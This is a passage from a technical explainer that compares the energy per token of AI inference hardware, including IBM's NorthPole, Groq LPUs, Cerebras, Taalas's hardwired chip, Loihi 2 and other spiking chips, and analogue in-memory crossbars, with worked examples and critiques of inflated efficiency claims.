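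With one user on each machine, the NorthPole machine would generate about 1,000 tokens a second. If its 16 cards still drew their full 672 watts, its lead over the H100 would shrink to 2.6-fold. The actual lead would be larger, by an amount that depends on how much less power the cards draw when idle.

IBM's way of counting power also favours NorthPole. The team measured its own cards, at 42 watts each, but assigned each GPU a fixed figure at all batch sizes, which was 700 watts for the H100. Appuswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this may underrate the GPUs. Adiletta and colleagues found that H100s generating text drew 34% of their rated power. At that level, the 72.7 figure would fall to about 25. The number formats also differed. NorthPole calculated in 4-bit numbers, while the GPUs used 4-bit weights but 16-bit activations (the values that pass between layers), because the team knew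 of no GPU software that could use 4 bits for both. The team attributes NorthPole's lead mainly to memory bandwidth and secondarily to precision.

The operating point has just as large an effect on newer hardware. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the company's own inference chip with Nvidia's GB200 on gpt-oss-120b. With both chips set for maximum throughput, Jalapeño processed 1.9 times as many tokens per second per kilowatt. At the fastest speed per user that the GB200 could reach, the ratio was 53.7. The ratio rose mainly because the GB200 fell from 44,960 tokens per second per kilowatt to 427, a factor of 105. Any chip that stays efficient at high speed will show a very large advantage over a GPU run at its lowest latency.

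*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) uses the 72.7 figure as evidence that regulations that count arithmetic operations fail to capture the gains of event-driven chips, a claim IBM did not make. It also cites the IBM paper for the statement that neuromorphic systems learn continuously. But NorthPole's cores follow a fixed schedule rather than responding to events, its weights do not change after loading, and it performs about 3 billion MACs per token for this model, just as a GPU does. NorthPole is therefore poor evidence for the case against counting operations, whether or not that case is sound.

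### Joules per token

Energy per token is easier to compare across machines than a ratio, provided it is clear what the energy includes. For the 3-billion-weight model, 672 watts divided by 28,356 tokens a second gives 0.024 joules per token, counting only the cards. The later system that DeBole and colleagues built has 288 cards in one rack and runs three copies of the 8-billion-weight model. Each copy serves 28 users, who each receive a token every 2.8 milliseconds, so the rack produces 30,000 tokens a second. The rack draws about 30 kilowatts, scaled up from 10.0 kilowatts measured for one copy. It therefore uses about 1 joule per token, roughly forty times as much as the smaller system.

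| System and model | Power counted | Joules per generated token |
|---|---|---|
| 16 NorthPole cards, 3 billion weights | Cards, measured | 0.024 |
| 84 NorthPole cards, 8 billion weights | Cards, at the 50 W allotted to each | 0.41 |
| The same 84 cards | Whole servers, measured | 0.97 |
| One B200, Qwen 3 32B, batch 512 | GPU, measured | 0.15 |
| GB200, gpt-oss-120b, maximum throughput | Chips, at rated power | about 0.2 |

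Part of the fortyfold rise comes from counting the servers, fans and power supplies, which use more than half of the 10 kilowatts. The part due to the cards themselves still grew 17-fold, for a model less than three times the size. The most likely reason is that the larger model runs as a long pipeline of 81 stages. Each of the 28 users can have only one token in the pipeline at a time, so at least 53 stages are idle at any moment. More users would keep more stages busy, but there is no memory left for their conversations. The larger model also uses 8-bit activations, which halve the speed of the arithmetic.

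Reading the weights takes only a small part of this system's time. At 13 terabytes a second, reading all 4 gigabytes once, card after card, takes about 0.3 of the 2.8 milliseconds per token. The remaining time must go mostly to attention, transfers between cards and servers, and coordination among them.

The bottom two rows of the table are for batched GPUs. Chung and colleagues measured the B200 figure. The GB200 figure comes from OpenAI's results, which count tokens read and tokens written together. Each request in that test had about 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer, so attributing all the energy to the answer multiplies the 0.022 joules per token by nine. Both GPUs ran larger models than either Granite model, yet used less energy per token than NorthPole did on 8 billion weights. If GPUs take 60% of a server's energy, as Niu and colleagues found, counting the whole server raises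 the B200's figure from 0.15 joules per token to 0.25, which is still a quarter of NorthPole's.

NorthPole's best result, 0.024 joules, is lower than the B200's, but the B200 was running a model more than ten times as large. Per weight, NorthPole used 8 picojoules and the B200 used 5, even though the B200's 16-bit weights take more energy to move and multiply than 4-bit ones. However, NorthPole's 12-nanometre process is several generations older, and each of its users got a thousand tokens a second, far more than anyone can expect in a batch of 512. Prompt lengths also differed. A NorthPole made in a current process might well use less energy per weight than the B200, but on the published figures a modern GPU with a full batch uses no more than NorthPole does.

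NorthPole does better against a GPU of its own generation. According to The Next Platform, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as Nvidia's V100, which has nearly the same area and number of transistors and is also made on a 12-nanometre process. Some of that lead probably comes from low-precision arithmetic, which the V100's matrix units do not support. Image recognition also suits the chip because the whole network can fit on one card. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *NorthPole AI Processor Flight Testing* describes trials in an aircraft, where the chip might identify objects in aerial images using little power, far from any data centre.

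If it has a future, that may be where it lies. DeBole and colleagues connected their rack to IBM's commercial cloud software, but in late 2025 they still called the system a research prototype. Modha, who led the work, left IBM in July 2026.

### Groq and Cerebras

Other companies have gone further in commercializing the same idea. Their chips fall on a scale from memory beside the processor to weights built into the circuit. Designs lower in the table bring the weights closer to the arithmetic but give up capacity or flexibility. Processing inside DRAM is the hardest to place because it keeps the capacity of DRAM but leaves room for only simple arithmetic.

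| Where the weights are | Example | Capacity | Bandwidth | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked DRAM beside the processor | Nvidia Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | Energy and time for every read |
| DRAM with arithmetic inside it | Various designs | That of DRAM | Higher than the chip's external connections allow | Weak arithmetic, hard to program |
| SRAM beside the arithmetic | Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | Hundreds of chips per model |
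| SRAM across a whole wafer | Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | Not compared here | One enormous chip |
| Fixed in the circuit | Taalas HC1 | One model of 8 billion weights | No reading needed | Cannot change models |

Groq, a Californian company, built a chip it calls a language processing unit (LPU). According to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*, the first version had only 230 megabytes of SRAM, about as much as NorthPole, so even medium-sized models needed many chips. In December 2025 Nvidia hired Groq's engineers and licensed the technology. The current chip, the Groq 3 LPU, has 500 megabytes. The table's figures for this chip and Nvidia's Rubin GPU come from CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU*. At those memory bandwidths, the LPU can read its whole memory in about 3 microseconds and the GPU in 13 milliseconds. But a full rack of 256 LPUs holds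 128 gigabytes, less than half as much as one Rubin GPU.

Nvidia offers the LPU as a companion to its GPUs, not a replacement. According to Nvidia, Rubin GPUs process the prompt and carry out attention, while the LPUs run the feed-forward layers and the experts, which hold most of a model's weights. This division makes sense because those weights are the same for every user and never grow, whereas the key-value cache grows with each conversation and soon overflows any SRAM.

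In August 2026 Nvidia announced that the LPU racks were in full production and that Nebius would be the first cloud company to offer them. In a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the system ran Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, with 100,000 tokens of context and generated about 3,400 tokens a second, four times as many as the next fastest platform. These speeds don't show that the system saves energy. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports from Nvidia's own presentation that total throughput per watt falls as more of the work moves to LPUs, and that GPUs remain the most efficient when users can wait.

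The LPU has no branching, and a compiler schedules every operation and every message between chips in advance. Its power consumption is predictable enough for the rack to request current from its regulators ahead of time. The combined system is less regular, because the GPUs and any outside key-value cache don't follow the compiler's schedule, and a separate chip has to pass data between the GPUs and the LPU.

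Cerebras avoids the boundaries between chips by making each chip from a whole silicon wafer. Willison (2024) describes its WSE-3 as 57 times the size of an H100, with 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory. The company advertised 1,800 tokens a second on Llama 3.1 8B and 450 on the 70-billion-weight version. At 16 bits per weight, the smaller model fits on one wafer, but the larger one takes up 140 gigabytes and would need at least four. Cerebras is now a listed company, and in 2026 AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, announced a joint inference system with it.

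### Arithmetic inside DRAM

Designers can also leave the weights in DRAM and do the arithmetic there, which is called processing-in-memory. A DRAM chip consists of many banks of memory cells, which together can supply far more data than the chip's external connections can carry. Small multiply-and-add circuits are therefore placed beside the banks. The processor sends in a short list of inputs, the circuits multiply it by the weights stored in each bank, and the chip returns only the sums.

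Arithmetic next to the cells could avoid much of the energy spent moving data out of the memory, which is 88% of the energy of a long HBM read in the breakdown by Adiletta and colleagues. HBM reads account for 30 to 50% of an H100's energy at small batch sizes, so this could save at most about 44% of the whole GPU's energy, before counting the energy the new circuits use.

DRAM factories optimize their process for cells that hold charge, so the logic they make is slow and bulky. That rules out heavy arithmetic, so the best candidate for processing in memory is attention, which reads each conversation's cache and does little arithmetic on each number. Attention is also the step that batching does not help and whose cache overflows the SRAM of a NorthPole or an LPU. Patel and Singh call processing-in-memory the most promising near-term response to the memory problem and expect it to work alongside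 GPUs. They class it as emerging, while they count GPUs and custom chips such as Groq's as in production.

### One model per chip

Taalas, a Toronto start-up founded in 2023, goes further than any of these companies by making the weights part of the circuit. Its HC1 chip runs only Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) explains that the transistors embody both the weights and the route that data takes through the model. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that the chip has around 53 billion transistors.

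That works out at fewer than seven transistors per weight, including those that do the arithmetic. Ordinary SRAM needs six transistors per bit, so storing a 4-bit weight would take 24, without any arithmetic. The 84 NorthPole chips that IBM used for its own 8-billion-weight model contain about 1,850 billion transistors, 35 times as many as the HC1. The HC1's weights are small enough to fit on one chip because they cannot be rewritten.

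Taalas says its HC1 generates almost 17,000 tokens a second for one user. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) reports that it is about ten times as fast as the Cerebras chip and draws a tenth of the power. Multiplying these figures to get a hundredfold saving in energy per token would repeat the problem with IBM's 72.7, because the Cerebras speed is for one user and a machine that size normally serves many at once.

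The HC1's weights are permanent, but developers can partly change the model's behaviour with low-rank adapters, small sets of additional weights whose output the chip adds to that of the fixed ones. According to The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, this offers great scope to developers who are good at training adapters. An adapter can specialize the old model or change its style, but it is unlikely to make a weak model strong. The same article reports that DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, reached about 12,000 tokens a second per user on a set of such chips, though so far only in simulation.

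In August 2026 AMD agreed to buy Taalas and said it would combine the technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). The commercial difficulty is that models go out of date quickly. Llama 3.1 8B was running on Cerebras hardware in August 2024, a year and a half before the HC1 appeared. A data centre can load a new model onto its GPUs the day it comes out, but changing the model on a fixed-weight chip requires new silicon. Modha (2026), in *False Positives and False Negatives*, points out that sending a chip design to the factory is irreversible and that a mistake wastes a year and the budget. For Taalas, a mistake could also mean choosing a model that customers no longer want by the time the chips arrive.

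## Chips that compute only when a spike arrives

NorthPole and Groq's LPU shorten the path between weights and arithmetic units, but they still follow a fixed schedule of multiplications, even when an input is zero. Event-driven chips skip the multiplications by zero, which are common in a spiking network because most units are silent most of the time. The energy saved depends on how rarely the units fire and how much energy it takes to deliver each spike.

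### A neuron over four time steps

The formula for a spiking unit in the first section did not include the reset after a spike. In the version that Fono, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable AI*, recommend for implementation, the reset subtracts the threshold *θ* from the unit's internal state *v*:

*v*(*t*) = *λv*(*t*−1) + Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ(*t*) − *θs*(*t*)

If the decayed previous state and the new input together reach *θ*, the unit fires and *s*(*t*) is 1. Otherwise, *s*(*t*) is 0 and so is the last term. Subtracting *θ* preserves any excess over the threshold, whereas resetting *v* to zero would discard it. Engineers call the unit "leaky integrate-and-fire" when *λ* is below 1 and "integrate-and-fire" when *λ* is exactly 1.

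Take a unit with a threshold of 1, a *λ* of 0.9 and two inputs, A with weight 0.6 and B with weight 0.5.

| Step | Spike arrives on | Old state after fading | New input | Total | Fires? | State kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No | 0.6 |
| 2 | Neither | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 | No | 0.54 |
| 3 | B | 0.486 | 0.5 | 0.986 | No | 0.986 |
| 4 | A | 0.887 | 0.6 | 1.487 | Yes | 0.487 |

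Without the leak, the total at step 3 would have been 1.1 and the unit would have fired one step earlier. The timing of the input therefore matters as well as its amount. Because a spike is always worth 1, the unit just adds the weight and never has to multiply an input by it. Step 2 still takes some energy because the chip has to read the state, apply the leak and write the result back even when no spike arrives.

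The simplest way to represent a number with spikes is a rate code, in which the number of spikes over *T* time steps stands for the value. Five steps can express six values, from zero spikes to five. If a unit has no leak and its input at each step is at least zero and below the threshold, the number of output spikes is the weighted sum of the input spikes divided by the threshold, rounded down. In the example, A fired twice and B once, which gives 1.7 and therefore one output spike.

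### Following a spike through Loihi 2

Loihi 2 is a 31-square-millimetre chip with up to 128 neuron cores. According to Intel, each core has 192 kilobytes of memory and holds up to 8,192 neurons. The memory stores the neurons' states, the weights of all their incoming connections, and a short program that describes how a neuron behaves. Six ordinary processors on the chip handle setup, input and output.

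When a neuron's state crosses its threshold, its program issues a spike instruction and the core puts a message on the chip's internal network. According to *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha, 2026), each router serves four cores and passes the message to a neighbouring router, first along its row and then up or down the column, until it reaches the right core. The receiving core looks up the sender's weights and adds each one to the running sum of its target neuron. The shortest possible time step takes less than 200 nanoseconds.

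The first Loihi chip could send only binary spikes, the all-or-nothing kind in the example. Loihi 2 also allows graded spikes, which carry a whole number of up to 32 bits. The receiving core must multiply that number by the weight, a step binary spikes avoid, but one graded spike can replace several binary ones. For example, sending the value 5 takes one graded spike instead of the five needed by a rate code. Programs typically use 8 bits, which Intel says adds negligible energy.

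Graded spikes make it practical to run ordinary networks that transmit only changes. Loihi 2, the latest version of the best-known spiking chip, does much of its work with these messages, which carry numerical values, unlike conventional all-or-nothing spikes. In simulations of a network that steers a car from video, Intel found that this method on Loihi 2 was more than ten times as fast and as energy-efficient as a rate-coded network on the first Loihi, although some of the gain came from the newer chip.

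Hala Point, Intel's largest Loihi 2 system, is a research machine first installed at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. It has 1,152 chips, holds up to 1.15 billion neurons and draws up to 2.6 kilowatts. Intel says it can run conventional networks at up to 20 quadrillion operations per second, with an efficiency of more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt. At 2.6 kilowatts, that top speed is only about 7.7 trillion operations per second per watt, so the two figures cannot both describe the machine at full power. An H100 at its peak reaches about 1.4 trillion per watt, but with 16-bit numbers, which take more energy to process than 8-bit ones.

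SpiNNaker 2, from the Technical University of Dresden and the University of Manchester, uses more conventional parts. Each chip has about 150 small Arm processors of the kind found in household devices. Each processor has its own memory and simulates its neurons in software. Programmers can therefore run almost any neuron model, but the processors use energy to fetch and decode instructions, a step that more specialized circuits avoid. The chip also has circuits for the multiplications that ordinary neural networks need. *Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators* (Yik, Gallego Gomez and colleagues, 2025) places both chips in one architectural family, in which many cores, each with its own memory, exchange messages over a network.

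### How rarely a unit has to fire

Supporters of spiking networks often compare them with ordinary networks that use much more precise numbers, which favors the spiking networks. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) makes a fairer comparison. A rate-coded unit that runs for *T* steps can express *T* + 1 values, and an ordinary unit needs log₂(*T* + 1) bits, rounded up, to express as many. The paper therefore matches each spiking network with an ordinary "twin" that has the same layout and weights but passes numbers of that many bits between its layers. At *T* = 5, the twin uses 3-bit numbers.

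Their energy model counts arithmetic, reads of weights and internal states, and the movement of messages between cores. Leaving out the arithmetic and the internal states, which contribute little here, the energy per input connection is roughly

*E*(spiking) = *Tr*(*e* + *w*)

*E*(twin) = *bd* + *w*

Here *r* is the spike rate, the average share of time steps in which a unit fires, and *b* is the twin's number of bits. Reading a weight takes energy *w*. Sending one spike as a separate message takes *e*, which Yan and colleagues set at 3 picojoules based on published figures for the first Loihi. Sending a bit in a steady, scheduled stream takes *d*, which they measured at 0.25 picojoules on a different chip network. The stream needs less energy per bit because it does not attach an address to every message. In the model, each network uses whichever method needs less energy. Near the break-even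 point, the spiking network sends separate messages while the twin uses a stream.

At *T* = 5, the two networks use the same energy at a spike rate of 5.7%, and above that rate the twin uses less. At 5.7%, an input sends 5 × 0.057 = 0.285 spikes on average, which takes 0.86 picojoules. The twin sends one 3-bit number, which takes 0.75 picojoules. The spiking network offsets its higher transport energy by reading a weight only when a spike arrives, while the twin reads every weight once.

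The 5.7% threshold depends on several assumptions, including 4-bit weights, 4,096 inputs per unit and a twin in which 80% of the values are zero. With 8-bit weights, the threshold is 29.7% for one time step and 8.2% for three. It falls as *T* grows because a rate code may need up to *T* spikes for a value that takes only a few bits in the twin. The threshold is most sensitive to the energy of moving data. Raising or lowering either transport figure by half moved the threshold at *T* = 5 to between 3.4% and 10.8%, while the same change to the energy of additions or multiplications hardly moved it.

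Yan and colleagues also trained pairs of networks, measured how often their units fired, and put those rates into the model. VGG16, RepVGG and the Transformer in the table are standard network designs. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are sets of images to classify, and SST-2 is a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative.

| Network and task | *T* | Spike rate | Accuracy of spiking network | Its energy relative to the twin |
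|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 5.5% | 82.1% | 0.99 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 6.4% | 90.7% | 1.03 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 7.1% | 91.8% | 1.41 |
| RepVGG, ImageNet | 10 | 12.4% | 78.2% | 2.23 |
| Transformer, SST-2 | 3 | 34.0% | 89.9% | 1.50 |
| Transformer, SST-2 | 15 | 30.4% | 91.6% | 3.76 |

Only one spiking network in the table uses less energy than its twin. It saves 1%, and it is nearly ten percentage points less accurate than the same design at *T* = 5. Even with a firing rate of 5.5%, it saves no more than that because image networks already reuse each weight so often that skipping some of the reads saves little. In the Transformers, about a third of the units fire at each step, so streaming everything is the best option for both the spiking network and its twin. The ratio of the spiking network's energy to its twin's then settles near *T* divided by the twin's number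 of bits, or 3.75 for 15 steps and a 4-bit twin.

These results come from a model of the hardware, and its least certain assumption is that sending a bit as an event takes twelve times as much energy as sending it in a stream. When Yan and colleagues varied that ratio for 12 versions of VGG16, the spiking network used less energy in all 12 with a ratio of 1, in 11 with a ratio of 4, and in none with a ratio of 64. Reducing the energy needed to deliver events would therefore change the result. Even then, the largest saving in these tests was 46%, far below the hundredfold savings often promised for neuromorphic chips. The model also leaves out the energy used for scheduling and arbitration, and this omission probably favours the spiking network.

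A better way of encoding values in spikes also helps. If each active unit fires only once and the spike's timing encodes the value, the spiking version of VGG16 comes out ahead in five of six settings on CIFAR-10, by up to 34%, and in two of six on the harder CIFAR-100. This calculation uses activity from existing networks, so it doesn't show that a network using this encoding would be as accurate.

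The threshold applies to binary spikes, and graded spikes make the comparison more favourable to the twin. Yan and colleagues count 3 picojoules for every bit of a separate message, so a 3-bit event takes 9 picojoules. If Intel is right that the extra bits add almost no energy, the twin could send only its non-zero values, 20% of the total, at about 3 picojoules each. That would take 0.6 picojoules per input instead of 0.75, and the break-even spike rate would drop to about 4%. An event-driven chip may therefore save energy by running something other than a classic spiking network.

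### Why counting additions misleads

Delivering a spike can take far more energy than the addition it triggers. In the figures Yan and colleagues use for a 22-nanometre process, the addition takes 0.054 picojoules and the delivery takes 3, about 55 times as much. Many papers leave out delivery when they estimate the energy of a spiking network. They count its additions, count the multiplications of an ordinary network, and assign each operation a fixed amount of energy. Because multiplying takes more energy than adding, the spiking network usually appears to use less.

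It also leaves out repeated memory access. Unless the chip can reuse a weight across time steps, it must fetch the weight again for every spike, up to *T* times for one input. It must also read and write each neuron's state at every step. A fair non-spiking twin, meanwhile, multiplies 3-bit numbers, which takes far less energy than multiplying the 16- or 32-bit numbers of an unoptimized network.

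Energy estimates for spiking large language models differ especially widely. In *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) converted models with 7 to 14 billion weights into spiking form and report up to 13 times less energy use than a 4-bit version. Yan and colleagues calculate that a spiking Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights, run for 15 steps, would use 3.8 times as much energy as its non-spiking twin. The two groups use different spike codes. Xu and colleagues allow negative spikes, which halves the number of time steps, and suppress weak activity until units fire in roughly 10 to 20% of steps. That should narrow the gap, but 10% is still high by Yan and colleagues' standards unless the number of steps is very small. Only measurements on a real chip would settle which estimate is closer.

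### Sensors that mostly see nothing

Yan and colleagues ran their tests on photographs and text, where every input contains plenty of information. An event camera suits a spiking chip better because each of its pixels reports only changes in brightness. A still scene therefore produces almost no data, and the spike rate falls without any special training.

SynSense, a neuromorphic chip company, combines such a camera with a spiking processor on a single chip called Speck. Xu and colleagues cite a static power of 0.42 milliwatts, which the chip draws whether or not anything happens, and 0.7 to 15 milliwatts in typical vision tasks. A coin cell holds about 700 milliwatt-hours, enough to supply 0.42 milliwatts for more than two months or 15 milliwatts for about two days. Speck's nine cores have no common time step and go idle when no input arrives. The chip is very limited because each core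 holds exactly one layer of the network.

BrainChip's AKD1000, another commercial chip, has 80 cores and runs conventional image networks but transmits only the non-zero values. Yik and colleagues measured both the AKD1000 and Speck, but published relative results, not watts. Training the AKD1000's network to produce more zeros cut its energy use 4.4-fold and its running time 4.3-fold with no loss of accuracy. On Speck, whose spiking network already produced few spikes, similar training cut energy use by about a third but barely changed the running time.

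An event camera would suit the warehouse robot from the first section while it stands in an empty aisle. When the robot is moving past shelves and a worker steps out, many pixels change at once and the chip has to compute much more. The chip's average power may be tiny, but the robot's designers have to plan for the busiest moment because the robot must brake then.

### The busiest core sets the pace

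On a chip whose cores wait for one another, the slowest core determines how long each time step takes. Timcheck and colleagues, who work at Intel, turned this into a formula for Loihi 2:

*step time* ≥ max(*N*₁*t*₁, *N*₂*t*₂, *N*₃*t*₃, *L*/*B*, *t*ₛ)

The first three terms cover neuron updates, weight operations and memory reads. Each is the count on the core that performs the most of that operation, multiplied by the time one operation takes. *L* is the number of bits crossing the most crowded link in the network, and *B* is that link's bandwidth. The last term, *t*ₛ, is the time the cores need to synchronize. The formula gives only a lower limit, but its predictions had a correlation of at least 0.97 with measured times.

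Speed depends partly on which cores programmers assign the neurons to. For one workload limited by message traffic, Timcheck and colleagues tried different arrangements of 16 cores and found that an X shape was fastest, because it kept messages from crowding onto the same links. Yik and colleagues found that spacing out the cores used for a layer worked better than filling the chip in order.

Uneven activity across layers can also cancel most of the benefit of silent units. Yik and colleagues varied the share of silent units on the AKD1000 and Loihi 2. When they spread the silent units evenly over all layers, time and energy fell steadily as that share rose. When they concentrated them in some layers, the network-wide average no longer predicted either, because the busy layers still slowed the whole network. In a network that steers a car from video, they adjusted the thresholds layer by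 layer to even out the load. The number of messages fell by only about a fifth, but the chip ran 2.2 times as fast and used less than half the energy.

Removing weights from image networks on the AKD1000 and Loihi 2 helped less than researchers had hoped. Deleting even 90% of them did not make the chips faster, and it saved less energy than increasing the share of silent units from 20% to 40%. Each message in an image network makes the chip fetch only a few weights, and working out which ones are missing can take longer than reading them all. In a network that cleans up sound, where every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, deleting weights worked about as well as silencing units.

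These findings bear on NeuroBench, a benchmark that a large group of neuromorphic researchers developed to compare their results. Its algorithm track, which doesn't require any particular chip, scores a network on the memory it needs, the share of missing connections, the share of silent units and the number of weight operations. Timcheck and colleagues point out that none of these measures accounts for the demands of communication. The measures also don't reflect how evenly the work is spread. Yik, who was also the lead author of NeuroBench, has thus shown that some of its measures are poor guides to speed and energy use on real chips. They remain useful for comparing algorithms before a chip is available, but a claim about energy use requires measuring the complete task on the hardware, at a stated accuracy.

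### Language models on Loihi 2

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, ran a language model with 370 million weights on 24 Loihi 2 chips. To suit the hardware, they chose a design whose main weights can take only three values (a negative number, zero and the matching positive number), so the chip subtracts, skips or adds instead of multiplying. The model also replaces attention with a fixed-size memory that it updates after every token, so it has no growing key-value cache and uses the same energy per token however long the text becomes.

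For comparison, they ran two ordinary transformer models of similar size on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later projected the performance of a version with many more silent units. All figures in the table are for generating text for one user.

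| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second | Millijoules per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Loihi 2 chips | 370 million weights | 41.5 | 405 | Measured |
| 24 Loihi 2 chips | Same model | 71.3 | 59 | Estimated from one chip |
| 24 Loihi 2 chips | Same model with more silent units | 224 | 75 | Projected |
| Jetson Orin Nano | Transformer, 400 million weights | 13–15 | 719–1,200 | Measured |
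| Jetson Orin Nano | Qwen, 500 million weights | 13–15 | 785–1,200 | Measured |

In measurements, Loihi 2 used about half as much energy per token as the Jetson for short texts and a third as much for long ones. It saved energy by being faster. On short texts, the Loihi 2 system drew more power than the Jetson, about 17 watts compared with 11, calculated by multiplying energy per token by tokens per second.

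The compared systems also differed in more than their chips. The Jetson ran transformers with 16-bit numbers, and Abreu and colleagues could not run their own model on it because the Jetson lacked the necessary software support. Compressing the Jetson's models to 8 or 4 bits would probably have reduced its energy use. The Loihi 2 figure excludes the layers that convert between words and the model's internal numbers, which were not run on the chips. The Loihi 2 model was also less accurate, averaging about 40% on six tests of reasoning and general knowledge, compared with 51% for the Qwen model and about 33% for random guessing.

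Very little of the measured saving came from silent units. According to Richter and colleagues, zero inputs let the original model skip only about 10% of its operations. Most of the saving must come from simple arithmetic, local memory and the absence of attention, none of which requires an event-driven chip.

Abreu and colleagues measured one chip, which holds one of the model's 24 blocks, and estimated from it that all 24 would need 59 millijoules per token. The full system used almost seven times as much. It drew about four times the expected power and ran 1.7 times slower, partly because of communication between chips. During text generation, only one chip works at a time, while the others sit idle but still draw static power. Abreu and colleagues expect further optimization to bring the system closer to the estimate.

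Richter and colleagues tried to reduce the model's activity by adding a threshold before each layer that sets small values to zero, and by training the model with a penalty for every value that remained. The sparsest version could skip 80% of its operations, and its average score fell from 41.9% to 39.7%. Without running it on Loihi 2, they estimated that it would use 75 millijoules, a 5.4-fold improvement on the measured 405. The estimate assumes that time and energy fall almost in proportion to the number of operations, with a small extra saving from lighter traffic between chips.

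That is probably optimistic. Yik and colleagues found that once weight operations are few enough, updating the neurons limits the chip's speed, and silencing more units no longer makes it faster. The paper's headline figures, 37 times the speed of the Jetson and a sixteenth of the energy, are for reading a 500-token prompt. For generating text, the projected energy saving is about tenfold.

Serving many users at once might save Loihi 2 as much energy as inactive neurons do. Generating text takes a measured 405 millijoules per token, but reading a prompt takes only 3.7, because the tokens follow one another through the chips and keep them all busy. Filling the chips in the same way with the next tokens of different users should bring generation close to 3.7 millijoules, though it would take at least 160 users and enough memory to hold each one's state. Abreu and colleagues tested only one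 user at a time. Generation currently uses about 1,100 picojoules per weight. At 3.7 millijoules per token it would use about 10, not far from NorthPole's 8 and the B200's 5.

All this is far from frontier scale. DeepSeek R1, an open model from early 2025, has about 1,800 times as many weights as the model on Loihi 2. Abreu and colleagues expect their model to need 31 chips with the vocabulary layers included, or 12 million weights per chip. At that density, DeepSeek R1 would need about 56,000 chips. Even at Intel's stated maximum of 120 million connections per chip, it would need about 5,600 chips, or five systems the size of Hala Point. Loihi 2 has no external DRAM to hold weights that don't fit on the chip. Intel acknowledged in 2021 that the technology would be commercially viable only if engineers could fit far more onto each chip.

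## Analogue arrays that multiply inside the memory

NorthPole and Loihi 2 keep their weights in SRAM beside the arithmetic circuits, but they must still read each weight before using it. In an analogue array, the device that stores a weight also multiplies by it, and the wire it sits on adds up the results. The best arrays use about a tenth of a picojoule or less per multiply-accumulate (MAC), but the answer is slightly wrong, by an amount that differs from chip to chip and changes over time.

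### Multiplying with Ohm's law

In a crossbar, the grid of wires and memory devices described in the first section, inputs arrive on the horizontal wires and outputs leave on the vertical ones. The multiplication of each voltage *V* by a conductance *G* follows from Ohm's law, and the addition of the currents from Kirchhoff's current law. The current at the end of column *j* is therefore

*I*ⱼ = *V*₁*G*₁ⱼ + *V*₂*G*₂ⱼ + … + *V*ₙ*G*ₙⱼ

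which is the weighted sum that every unit of a neural network needs. All the columns work at once, so an array with 512 rows and 512 columns performs 262,144 MACs in one go.

Because weights are often negative and a conductance cannot be, most designs use two devices per weight, on separate columns, and subtract one current from the other. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) also describes a scheme with one device per weight, which raises all the conductances by a fixed offset and subtracts the current due to the offset.

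Take two inputs, *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1, and two outputs:

*y*₁ = 0.5*x*₁ − 0.3*x*₂ = 0.7

*y*₂ = 0.2*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂ = 1.2

If 0.1 volts represents an input of 1 and a conductance of 20 microsiemens (µS) represents a weight of 1, then a current of 2 microamperes (µA) represents an output of 1.

| Column | Device on row 1 (0.2 V) | Device on row 2 (0.1 V) | Total current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1, plus | 10 µS, 2.0 µA | 0 | 2.0 µA |
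| Output 1, minus | 0 | 6 µS, 0.6 µA | 0.6 µA |
| Output 2, plus | 4 µS, 0.8 µA | 16 µS, 1.6 µA | 2.4 µA |
| Output 2, minus | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the minus columns leaves 1.4 and 2.4 µA, which stand for 0.7 and 1.2.

Real devices do not follow Ohm's law exactly, and the current through phase-change memory is not quite proportional to the voltage. In *MEGATRON*, Nadalini, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem on their phase-change chip by keeping the voltage fixed and representing larger inputs with longer pulses. The chip then measures the total charge that arrives.

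### Errors along the way

The rest of the computer is digital, so one set of converters must turn the inputs into voltages or pulses, and analogue-to-digital converters (ADCs) must turn the column currents back into numbers. An ADC with *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ levels. If a 4-bit ADC covers the range from −4 to +4 µA in the example, its levels are 0.5 µA apart. It reads 1.4 µA as 1.5 µA, so the first output becomes 0.75 instead of 0.7. A narrower range would put the levels closer together but would cut off any current outside it.

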